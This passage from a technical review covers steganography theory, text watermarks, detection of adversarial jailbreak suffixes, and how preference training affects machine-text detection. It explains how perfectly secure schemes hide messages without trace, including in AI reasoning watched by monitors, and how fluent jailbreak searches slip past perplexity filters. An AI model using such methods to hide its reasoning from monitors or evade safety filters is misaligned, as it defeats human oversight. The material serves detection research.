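The first two tokens provide the same evidence, so the warden's best test is to count how often the third appears. In 200 tokens, the expected count is 20 without a message and 50 with one. Flagging every text with a count of 34 or more keeps the false positive and false negative rates both below 1%. With only 20 tokens, flagging a count of six or more catches 38% of stegotexts at a false positive rate of 1.1%.

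Distortion is easiest to detect where the next token is nearly certain. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in which a model is almost sure that the next token is "coli". If the alternatives together have a probability of 1% and a scheme uses them half the time, a single appearance of one of them provides 3.9 nats of evidence that the scheme was used.

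### Why perfect security is possible

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved exactly when a message can affect the text without changing the text's statistical distribution, even though the warden sees all of the text. In the schemes they analyse, Alice first encrypts her message into a string of bits that is uniformly random to anyone without the key, then uses this string to choose her text.

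The theorem uses a coupling, a way of pairing the outcomes of two distributions that leaves each distribution unchanged. A dance teacher, for example, can pair tall leaders with tall followers or pair everyone at random. The followers' heights are the same in both cases, so someone who sees only the followers learns nothing about how the teacher paired them. The warden is in the same position, seeing the texts but not the encrypted strings paired with them.

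A scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it pairs encrypted strings with texts through a coupling of the uniform distribution and the covertext distribution. This is because averaging the scheme's choices over all encrypted strings gives the stegotext distribution, and in a coupling this average is by definition the covertext distribution.

Pairing strings and texts at random is also a coupling, but the text then conveys nothing. The information it conveys about the string is

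H(string) + H(text) − H(string and text together),

where H is entropy. The message length fixes the first term and perfect security fixes the second. The most efficient perfectly secure scheme therefore has the lowest joint entropy, meaning that string and text determine each other as far as possible.

A hidden message can carry no more information than the entropy of the text. In the three-token example, covertext has an entropy of 1.30 bits per token, so 200 tokens could carry up to 259 bits without a trace. The distortion that made detection nearly certain raises the entropy to 1.5 bits per token, so it would have gained Alice at most 0.2 bits per token.

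Working systems come close to these limits. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, using the language model GPT-2 as the source of covertext, measured a divergence no larger than the computer's rounding error. The divergences of earlier methods were many orders of magnitude larger. Yan and Murawaki prove that their method has zero divergence and report that it uses around 100% of the available entropy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares six schemes with security proofs. Only the two from 2021 alter the model's distribution, and the other four were published since 2023.

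Strong pressure to hide a message can therefore leave less trace than weak pressure to produce better answers. If a developer picks the better of two answers, a detector that knows the objective can reach an AUROC of up to 0.67 on a single text. Alice can hide as much information as her text will hold while the warden's AUROC stays at 0.5.

### The square root law for imperfect schemes

If a scheme distorts the text, Alice can reduce the risk of detection by hiding less. Suppose she uses the distorted probabilities at only a random tenth of the positions, and the warden doesn't know which. Her message is a tenth as long, but the divergence falls by a factor of 63, from 0.072 to 0.00115 nats per token. For small distortions, the divergence is proportional to the square of the share of distorted positions.

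This leads to the square root law. If a share γ of n tokens is distorted, the total evidence is roughly nγ²/8 nats in this example, and the message length is proportional to nγ. To keep the evidence constant as the text grows, γ must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the message can grow only in proportion to √n. With a limit of 0.1 nats in total, Alice can distort about 13 positions in a text of 200 tokens and about 126 in a text of 20,000, so a text 100 times as long can carry a message only about ten times as long.

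*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for imperfect schemes, assuming that the cover is a stationary Markov chain, in which each element depends only on the one before, and that the changes are independent of one another. If the payload grows faster than √n, the warden will eventually catch Alice with near certainty, according to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of work mainly on images and other digital media.

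The square root law does not apply to perfectly secure schemes, whose capacity grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt" and traces the conflicting results to a disagreement over which steganographic algorithms are realistic. The 2009 proof came with a prediction that nobody was likely to build perfectly secure schemes for complex covers such as digital media, because neither side knows their distribution perfectly. That is still a good argument for photographs and human prose, but it fails for text from a language model because the model supplies the exact probabilities of its own output.

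### Which assumptions fail in practice

Perfect security requires that the encrypted message look random, that the arithmetic be exact, that Alice know the covertext distribution exactly, and that the cover itself raise no suspicion.

Good encryption meets the randomness requirement, but Yan and Murawaki warn that reusing the same random numbers for several tokens can expose a bias to a detector. Exact arithmetic is harder to achieve because computers round probabilities, and rounding can leave a pattern in a scheme that is perfect in theory.

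Reliability can also conflict with security. Bob's software may split the text into different tokens than Alice's did, which garbles the message. Yan and colleagues compare six remedies and find only one that both rules out these errors and leaves the distribution unchanged.

The assumption about the covertext distribution is the most fragile. A language model knows its own distribution, but the warden may be comparing Alice's letters with human letters. Yan and Murawaki separate the two problems with the triangle inequality for total variation (TV):

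TV(real channel, stegotext) ≤ TV(real channel, model) + TV(model, stegotext).

A perfect scheme reduces only the last term to zero. It hides the message among machine texts but doesn't make machine text look human. If the letters are supposed to be Alice's own writing, a detector of machine text may catch her, and it would do so just as often if they contained no message. If everyone in the prison sends letters from the same model, the detector gives the warden no reason to single her out.

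Alice can sometimes achieve perfect security without knowing the distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows how to do this for sources in which each symbol depends on at most k earlier ones, and Alice needs to know only k. It also shows that some assumption about the source is necessary. Human language has no obvious small k, since a name on the first page of a story affects the wording of the last page.

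The circumstances of a message can also raise suspicion. Cachin assumes that Alice would send such texts anyway. If a prisoner who has never written home suddenly sends 40 pages about gardening, the letter will attract attention however ordinary its prose. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that normal content changes over time and with outside events, which makes it hard to capture in a fixed distribution. These changes also make the warden's work harder, because unusual text may have an innocent cause.

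The warden's task is harder when the text is an AI model's reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that building a reference distribution of innocent reasoning is circular, since an investigator must first know which samples are innocent. They propose instead to measure how much more a text helps a reader who can decode it than one who cannot. Even a perfectly secure scheme may leave evidence in these effects on readers.

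### Wardens with limited computing power

To make any possible message look perfectly random, Alice and Bob need a secret key as long as the message. Real systems use a short key, perhaps 128 bits, and stretch it into a long string that only looks random. A warden with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and see whether one produced a readable message. Such a scheme therefore fails Cachin's test for perfect security once the text is long enough, although no real warden could carry out the search.

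Hopper and colleagues therefore define security against efficient wardens only. In their test, the warden submits messages he chooses to a source that either hides them in text, producing stegotext, or ignores them and returns ordinary text. He knows the scheme and the covertext distribution, and must guess which the source is doing. His advantage is the gap between the probability that he answers "stegotext" when the source hides messages and the probability that he gives that answer when it ignores them. The scheme is secure if, as the key gets longer, the advantage of every efficient warden shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/(key length).

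A warden with unlimited time can achieve an advantage of at most the total variation distance, which is zero under Cachin's perfect security. The computational definition allows a total variation distance close to 1, as long as nobody can find the difference in a reasonable time. In that case, the information-theoretic upper bounds on detection still hold, but they greatly overstate what an actual investigator could do.

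Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography in this sense is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and Alice can draw samples of ordinary communication. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. Alice doesn't need to know any probabilities, so the samples could come from a person or a camera.

Hiding 20 bits in one block of text this way, however, takes about 2²⁰, or a million, samples, and they proved that no scheme that must work for every kind of channel can do substantially better. Access to a language model's probabilities removes the need for so many samples. The samples must also be independent draws from exactly the right distribution, a requirement that Hopper and colleagues call the weakest point of their constructions. Two versions of a letter by the same person, for example, are not independent,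 because the writer will remember the first while writing the second.

### Watermarks: a signal for those with the key

A watermark is a signal that a developer builds into a model's output to recognize it later. Suppose a text has 40 places where the model would choose between two equally likely wordings, and a secret random 40-bit key determines the choices. To someone without the key, every combination of choices is as likely as before, so the text contains no evidence of the watermark. Someone with the key finds 40 matches out of 40, which would happen by chance about once in a trillion texts.

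In practice the developer uses one key for many texts, so the watermark has to stay hidden even from someone who collects many of those texts. The survey *SoK* (2024) defines a watermark as undetectable if nobody without the key can efficiently tell the watermarked model from the original, even by choosing prompts based on earlier answers. This is the computational standard of Hopper and colleagues, and the survey states that the stricter statistical version is impossible. An undetectable watermark also preserves quality on every efficiently computable measure, because any such measure on which the watermarked model scored lower could be used to detect the watermark.

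Many watermarks fall short of this standard. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) observes that any watermark distorting the model's distribution is detectable, and classifies four well-known schemes as detectable. A watermark can still be detectable if it leaves the distribution of each single answer unchanged. If one key makes a prompt produce the same answer every time, an outsider can notice the repetition by submitting the prompt twice.

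Undetectable watermarks exist if certain computing problems are hard. One approach uses pseudorandom codes, which *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes as error-correcting codes that look random to anyone without the decoding key. The error correction lets the developer read the watermark even after someone has altered part of the text. The security of several such codes depends on how hard it is to solve a problem called learning parity with noise, which is to recover a secret string of bits from many sums of its bits, some of them wrong. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes attacks on one family of these codes for specific parameters, so a watermark that is undetectable in theory may be detectable at the key and code sizes a developer chooses.

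## Experiments on prompts produced by adversarial search

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the refusal. An automated search for a jailbreak usually leaves the request unchanged and varies a short string after it, called the adversarial suffix, to make a forbidden answer more likely. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that most later studies use as a benchmark. Its suffixes looked like gibberish, with fragments of words, brackets and punctuation run together.

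The suffixes were unreadable because the objective did not reward readability and hardly any token sequences are readable. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens. Their high perplexity therefore comes from the program searching over arbitrary strings, rather than from the selection itself.

High perplexity also appears when the search has a different aim. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examines model fingerprints, which are secret prompts that let an owner recognize a copy of a model by its answer. Perplexity almost perfectly separated 128 fingerprints produced by a GCG-based search from real users' queries. The paper also notes that perplexity is the best possible test for distinguishing uniformly random tokens from text that follows a reference model. This is because every random string of a given length is equally probable,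 so the likelihood ratio depends only on the string's probability under the reference model. High perplexity can therefore indicate that a program searched among arbitrary strings, but not what the search was for.

### The first perplexity filters

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two perplexity filters. The first flagged any prompt with a higher perplexity than every prompt in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. The second split each prompt into chunks of 10 tokens and flagged it if any chunk's perplexity was too high. Across five models, at most 1% of the GCG prompts passed either filter. However, the first filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the second flagged 8.9%, or 16% with one of the scoring models. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable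 to reject about one benign query in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

Jain and colleagues also tested searches that had low perplexity as an additional objective. As the weight on low perplexity increased, the suffixes became less effective, until they worked no better than the harmful request alone. Jain and colleagues limited this conclusion to the optimizers available at the time. But *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) later reported a search that succeeded against a safety-tuned model despite a perplexity filter.

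*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used the small model GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, but some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts in the comparison scored ten times higher than the attacks. These ordinary prompts were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

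Length matters because perplexity is based on an average. Suppose each token of a request carries 5 bits of surprise and each token of a suffix carries 15. If both are 20 tokens long, the mean is 10 bits and the perplexity is 1,024. If the same suffix follows a request of 180 tokens, the mean is 6 bits and the perplexity is only 64. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text. They cautioned that they had tested only the default version of the attack, had scored prompts only with GPT-2, and had not covered the full range of real use with their ordinary prompts.

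### Searches that also reward readability

Later search methods select suffixes for readability as well as success, and perplexity filters work much less well against them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which the attack was in an email that Google's model Gemini retrieved. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable strings and poorly against one that produced readable text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how BEAST, a search that produces fairly fluent suffixes, affected perplexity. The suffix raised the prompt's average perplexity in nine of 21 examples and its maximum perplexity in only two. Ordinary prompts varied so much in perplexity that any threshold would have produced many errors.

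*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same perplexity filter against five search methods. In attacks on Vicuna-13B, the filter reduced GCG's success rate from 71% to 9%. AutoDAN, which produces more natural wording, had a success rate of 49% with or without the filter. The average success rate across all five methods and three models fell from 53% to 36% with the filter.

### Looking for the point where the text changes

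A readable suffix may differ from the request before it even if the perplexity of the whole prompt is normal. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for the position where the difference begins. It tracks next-token entropy, the model's uncertainty before each token, through the user's message and raises an alarm if the entropy stays high for long enough.

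The detector judges whether entropy is high by comparing it with the entropy of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message. The baseline μ is the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens, so a few extreme tokens don't distort it. The spread σ is the median distance from that baseline, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. If five system-prompt tokens had entropies of 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5 nats, μ would be 2.0, the median distance would be 0.5, and σ would be about 0.74.

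The detector then standardizes the entropy H at each token of the user's message and adds it to a running sum:

Z = (H − μ) / σ,

W = max(0, previous W + Z − k).

In the example, an entropy of 2.8 nats gives a Z of about 1.1. The sum W starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a long stretch of low entropy can't offset a later rise. The detector subtracts a constant k at every token so that small rises do not accumulate. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold, and places the start of the suffix just after the last point where W was zero. The statistician E. S. Page introduced this procedure, known as CUSUM, in 1954.

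With k = 0 and a threshold of 3, five standardized entropies would give the following result:

| Token | Z | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | Reset |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Estimated start of the suffix |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.3 | Alarm |

None of these tokens would reach the threshold alone. With k = 0.5, W would be only 1.8 at the fifth token, so there would be no alarm yet.

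CUSUM is provably optimal when each step adds the log-likelihood ratio of an independent observation. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that their version does not meet these conditions, because it uses entropy as a proxy for the log-likelihood ratio and the tokens of a text depend on one another.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts for each of six open models. The attacks came from five families: 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA, 312 from AdvPrompter and 100 from BEAST. They drew the benign prompts from a multilingual collection of questions and a collection of instructions, sampling them so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks.

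The table below compares three detectors. Windowed perplexity is the highest mean surprise in any short stretch of the message, using the best of five window lengths for each model. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are correct. Because half the prompts are attacks, a detector that flags every prompt has an F1 of 0.67.

| Model | Global perplexity, AUROC | Windowed perplexity, F1 / AUROC | Running sum of entropy, F1 / AUROC |
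|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

Global perplexity does no better than guessing because the benign prompts were deliberately matched to the attacks to make it fail. Its AUROC of 0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B is therefore no evidence of how it would perform on real traffic. The comparison between the running sum and windowed perplexity is more informative. The running sum is clearly better on three models and has little or no advantage on the others.

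The running sum also locates the suffix better than windowed perplexity does. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, and in all of these attacks the alarm came inside the suffix. The other 20.4% were benign. With windowed perplexity, the alarm came inside the suffix in 17.0% to 46.3% of flagged prompts, depending on the window length. Many of its other alarms came from benign prompts or from windows that straddled the start of the suffix.

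Most of the improvement comes from adding up the signal across tokens rather than from using entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running sum reached an F1 of 0.87 with token surprise and 0.82 with entropy. Thresholds on single tokens reached 0.73 with surprise and 0.70 with entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

Length may explain part of this advantage. The sampling equalized mean surprise but not token count, and with k = 0 the maximum of W tends to grow with message length even if entropy never shifts. If the attacks were longer than the benign questions, the extra length would help a running sum more than an average. The suffix also always comes last, where a growing sum is most likely to cross the threshold. A test with benign prompts as long as the attacks would show how much of the result is due to the suffix itself.

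The advantage disappeared when Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of attacks and tested the detector on that family. With k = 0, the mean F1 was 0.45 to 0.49 for the running sum and 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity, while their AUROCs remained comparable. Much of the drop in F1 for both detectors probably comes from the smaller share of attacks in this test. The LLaMA-2-7B results imply that the running sum catches roughly 85% of attacks and flags roughly 22% of benign prompts. At those rates, its F1 on a test with 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts would be about 0.57 even if the new family were no harder to detect. The remaining drop suggests that a threshold that works well for some searches works less well for others. Setting k to −0.5, which is outside the standard procedure, restored the running sum's lead to 0.02 to 0.03.

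A false positive rate near 22% is too high for blocking users. If 1% of prompts were attacks, only about 4% of the alarms would be correct. The detector could still be used to select prompts for a check that takes more computation. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated this on 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, with LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, as the second check. Screening with the running sum avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard without lowering its F1, while windowed perplexity avoided 18%.

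### Attacks in ordinary language

Many jailbreaks have no suffix. They set the harmful request inside a story, assign the model a character without restrictions, or spread the request over several innocent-looking questions. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord, and added some of their own. They audited six defences on six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks.

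The 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts, each run on six models at five thresholds, so they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. If the prompts were a random sample of such attacks, zero alarms in 100 would still be consistent with a true detection rate of about 3%. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the attacks are no more surprising than ordinary prompts, but they do not tabulate the perplexities of ordinary prompts. They also ran the filter only on attacks in ordinary language, so the audit does not show whether the same settings would have caught gibberish. The result still agrees with Alon and Kamfonas, whose classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

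Prompts also undergo selection when people try them, share the ones that work and adapt them, which is a slow search by hand. This selection need not raise the prompts' perplexity, because the candidates are ordinary prose. A detector would need to measure something closer to the objective, such as whether the prompt leads the model to give a harmful answer.

Pratap and colleagues tested a defence that scores the apparent harmfulness of each turn in a conversation and adds up the evidence with the CUSUM rule. In 6,000 conversations that spread an attack over four turns, it raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks (306 of 2,526) and 15.1% of the failed ones. They count the alarms on failed attacks as false, although some may have been correct warnings of an attempted attack. Either way, the alarms did not predict success. CUSUM can add up only the evidence in each turn, and here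 the individual turns looked harmless.

### Planting a trace for the search to find

A developer can also create a trace deliberately, by training a model so that searches against it tend to produce recognizable strings. Du and colleagues call their version of this defence TrapSuffix, renamed Snare in a later version of their paper. They chose 100 trap strings that are rare in normal writing and gave the model a small amount of further training. This training steers search programs toward suffixes that contain a trap string and makes the model less likely to give a harmful answer to them. A search is meant to either get stuck on a useless suffix or succeed with one that contains a trap string, so detection requires only a list of the strings. As with a watermark, the defender knows in advance what to look for, but the signal appears in the attacker's text instead of the model's.

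Du and colleagues ran each of five search methods against three models, using 100 harmful requests per model. Of the 1,500 attempts, 124 produced a harmful answer, and 109 of the successful suffixes (87.9%) contained a trap string. This rate depends heavily on one method, which produced 91 of the successful suffixes, all containing a trap string. For the other four methods, only 18 of 33 did.

The reported success rate counts a traceable attack as stopped, even if the model gave a harmful answer. The detailed results put this rate at about 1%. The abstract gives a figure below 0.01%, apparently because the fraction 0.01 was mislabeled as a percentage. If every harmful answer counts as a success, the rate is about 8%, compared with 53% for the undefended models. Most of the protection therefore came from searches failing to find a working attack, and tracing added less.

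The trace also depends on keeping the trap strings secret. When an attacker using GCG against one model knew and avoided 20% of them, 64% of the resulting suffixes still contained a trap string, and none did when the attacker avoided them all. No attack succeeded in either case, but each test used only 25 requests. Only four of 25 attacks (16%) succeeded in a similar test without the defence, so zero successes are weak evidence that the model resists an informed attacker.

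Du and colleagues flag any prompt that contains a trap string, a threshold they derived from the 80th percentile of ordinary prompts. At least 80% of ordinary prompts therefore contain no trap string, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%. The additional training lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Du and colleagues designed the defence for searches that revise a suffix step by step, and exclude attacks that work through the meaning of a prompt, such as the role-playing prompts in the audit.

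## Experiments on models trained to please human raters

Commercial detectors flag text from models with preference training far more often than text from base models, but raters' preferences are only one possible cause. Public assistants have also had supervised training on sample answers, their users often ask for explanations and advice, and the software that runs them may exclude unlikely words when generating text.

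### One model at three stages of training

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared three versions of Llama-7B: the base model, the model after supervised training, and the supervised model after reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised version. For question answering, they trained the models on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of sites where users ask questions and vote on the answers. For instruction following, they used models released by the AlpacaFarm project. They tested two detectors, the zero-shot Fast-DetectGPT and the commercial GPTZero, on 100 machine texts and 100 human texts per condition. The table gives the AUROC.

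| Task and detector | Base model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Question answering, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Question answering, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Reinforcement learning made text easier to detect in only one of Xu and Zubiaga's two tasks, though they conclude that it tends to do so in general, because answers become longer and more repetitive. In the other task, question answering, both detectors did worse after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. With 100 texts per class, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. The rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is much too large to be chance, but the fall from 0.91 to 0.84 is at the edge of what chance could produce. The question-answering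 results therefore count against the general conclusion, but they don't prove that reinforcement learning hides machine text.

Longer answers could explain much of the rise in detectability on the instruction-following task. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model answered in six words, while the version trained with reinforcement learning wrote four sentences, including unrequested advice on watering and sunlight. Supervised training alone made answers about three times as long on average. If each token is equally over-predictable, Fast-DetectGPT's score grows with the square root of the length. Assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread, tripling the length would raise an AUROC of 0.68 to about 0.79, almost exactly the value measured after supervised training. Length alone would account for the later 0.91 only if answers were about eight times as long as the base model's.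 This calculation may overstate the effect, because Xu and Zubiaga found Fast-DetectGPT fairly stable across lengths, whereas GPTZero improved much more on longer answers.

The human texts are another weakness. For instruction following, they were experts' answers to biomedical questions, while the models handled general requests, such as explaining badminton. This mismatch cannot produce the upward trend, because the human texts came from the same source at every stage, but it makes the individual values hard to interpret. Question answering was better matched, since the human texts were real Stack Exchange answers on topics similar to the models'. Reinforcement learning lowered the scores on this task, although many of the answers mix prose with code, which GPTZero may handle poorly.

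For the instruction-following task, AlpacaFarm used language models in place of human raters, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the sample answers for the supervised stage. A model trained on another model's answers may become easier to detect simply because it copies machine text, as Xu and Zubiaga also suggest.

### Loss of diversity

Preference training also seems to narrow the range of a model's answers, although Xu and Zubiaga have only weak evidence of this. The share of distinct word sequences in the output fell from 0.42 in the base model to 0.24 after supervised training and 0.18 after reinforcement learning. Part of this fall is an effect of answer length, because a six-word answer has little room for repetition. The average similarity in meaning between answers rose from 0.06 to 0.09 with supervised training, then fell to 0.07 with reinforcement learning, so on this measure reinforcement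 learning reversed some of the narrowing.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* found a threefold difference between two versions of Llama-3-8B, which is better evidence because it came from counting clusters of equivalent meaning. However, the comparison covered only the start and end of training. An earlier study by Robert Kirk and colleagues, cited in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, separated the stages and found that reinforcement learning reduced diversity significantly compared with supervised training alone.

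Someone with only one text cannot observe this loss. Suppose a base model gives four answers to a prompt with equal probability, and one has a reward 2β higher than each of the others, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. By the reweighting formula for preference training, the tuned model gives that answer 71% of the time and each of the others just under 10%. The favoured answer looks ordinary on its own, but two answers to the same prompt now match 53% of the time, compared with 25% before training. A researcher who can query the model repeatedly could measure the change, and perhaps a teacher with thirty essays on the same question could too.

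### Reward models as detectors

If preference training makes high-reward answers more likely, the reward is in theory the best test for that training. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) built a detector on this idea. It found that an ordinary reward model often scored the output of assistants such as GPT-4 higher than human writing. The paper's explanation is that training pushes models so far towards what raters like that they outscore people.

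The unmodified reward model tests this explanation most directly, and its results are mixed. Its AUROC was 0.928 on stories by GPT-4. Averaged over stories, news and biomedical answers, its AUROC was 0.790, and it caught only 16.7% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. The reward gap between human and machine text was smaller in biomedical answers than in stories or essays. Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training may concentrate on more common kinds of text.

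They then trained the reward model further, in three steps:

| Version of the detector | AUROC on GPT-4 text | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified reward model | 0.790 | 16.7% |
| Trained to prefer ChatGPT's answers to human answers to the same questions | 0.905 | 38.9% |
| Also penalized for changing its scores on its original training examples | 0.955 | 59.3% |
| Also trained to rank human texts partly rewritten by a model between the two | 0.979 | 77.0% |

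Most of the detection rate at the strict threshold therefore came from training the reward model on labelled examples of human and machine text. The result is a trained detector that starts from a reward model, so its success is not good evidence that tuned models overshoot human preference. It also detected text from a version of OLMo-7B that had supervised training but no preference training, with AUROCs between 0.941 and 0.992. Lee and colleagues think this is because supervised training implicitly teaches preferences, since people prefer the sample answers. The detector may equally have learned what machine text looks like in general. Its clearest failure was on text from Google's Gemini Pro, with an average AUROC of 0.824 and only 0.745 on news.

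The 2026 experiments of Liu and colleagues cast more doubt on the simple version of the idea. On a benchmark of text from four older assistants, the reward model that Lee and colleagues had started from reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.73 across the main tests, before any extra training. Two newer reward models did worse, although both had done well on a standard test of predicting preferences. One was close to 0.51, and the other was between 0.45 and 0.49, so it scored the human texts higher slightly more often than not. A likely reason is that a reward model learns to compare answers to the same request, whereas a detector has to compare texts on different subjects. A dull answer to a difficult question may get a low reward even if a highly tuned model wrote it.

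Liu and colleagues use the log-ratio of a tuned model's probability to its base model's as an implicit reward, so they don't need to train a reward model. The Llama-3.2-1B pair averaged 91.8 out of 100 on the benchmark, compared with 85.9 for the detector of Lee and colleagues. Newer or larger pairs are not reliably better. The Gemma-2B pair averaged 83.7, and its successor, Gemma-2-2B, averaged 77.1. The smallest Qwen2 pair averaged 82.8, while a larger pair from the next generation, Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged 69.7. Newer base models may have been trained on more text written by assistants, which would shrink the ratio. Liu and colleagues did not test this, however, and the relatively new Llama pair scored highest.

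Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, the best threshold changes with text length. When Liu and colleagues chose a threshold on texts of one length and applied it to texts of another, the average F1 was about 0.83 for the Llama pair and about 0.59 for the Gemma-2-2B pair. The implicit reward also does worse on human writing that a model has polished. The Llama pair's AUROC was 0.854 with polished texts, compared with 0.944 with human texts that had gone through a paraphraser. The benchmark counts polished texts as human, so a high score for one is an error about who wrote it, but the score may still be correct about optimization, because a tuned model chose much of the final wording.

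A simpler result from the same experiments also points to an effect of training. Liu and colleagues ran several older detectors twice, scoring once with a base model and once with its tuned version. Switching to the tuned version raised the average for plain log-likelihood from 66.4 to 77.5 with Llama-3.2-1B and from 65.7 to 72.5 with Gemma-2-2B. Both runs used the same texts, so the assistants' output must share something with the tuned models that the base models lack. That could come from supervised training as well as preference training, since the tuned models had been through both.

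### Counting features of style

The strongest claim against an effect of preference training rests on the 24-feature comparison in Rohan Mahapatra's *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*. Mahapatra chose features that a program can find by matching characters, including semicolons, bullet points, headers and the phrase "in conclusion". Each of 13 models wrote 1,000 texts on 15 essay topics. For each feature, Mahapatra divided its frequency in the model's output by its frequency in a large collection of human-written text. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

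On average, 83% of the features differed from their human frequency by more than 10%. Numbered lists were about 19 times as common as in the human collection, and semicolons were 3% as common. The table gives the mean ratios over the features for the four models that had both a base and a tuned version.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
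| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra takes this to mean that tuning does not make the style more extreme. But the mean ratio rose in three of the four pairs, and in one it rose thirteenfold. A difference this large can fail to reach significance only because the 24 ratios vary so much. The tuned OLMo model used headers about 2,097 times as often as its human collection, and that one ratio contributes about 87 (2,097 / 24) of the model's mean ratio of 104.6. A test based on the mean therefore has almost no power to detect changes in the other 23 features.

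A confidence interval is more informative here than the p-value. For Llama-3.2-3B, the mean ratio rose by 6.9. If the p-value came from an ordinary t-test, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −5 to +19, which is compatible with no effect and also with a tuned mean almost six times the base mean. To show that two versions are equivalent, a researcher must define a range of negligible differences beforehand and then find that the confidence interval lies entirely within it. These intervals are far too wide for that. Taking the logarithm of each ratio would give a fairer test, because a doubling would then count equally for every feature.

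The header ratio also depends heavily on the reference collection. Mahapatra compared OLMo with a sample of Dolma, a public collection of training text, but compared the Llama and Mistral models with the Pile, where headers are about 800 times more common. Measured against the Pile, the same OLMo output would have a header ratio of about 2.6 instead of 2,097. The Mistral comparison pairs a version 0.3 base model with a version 0.2 tuned model, so training is not the only difference between them.

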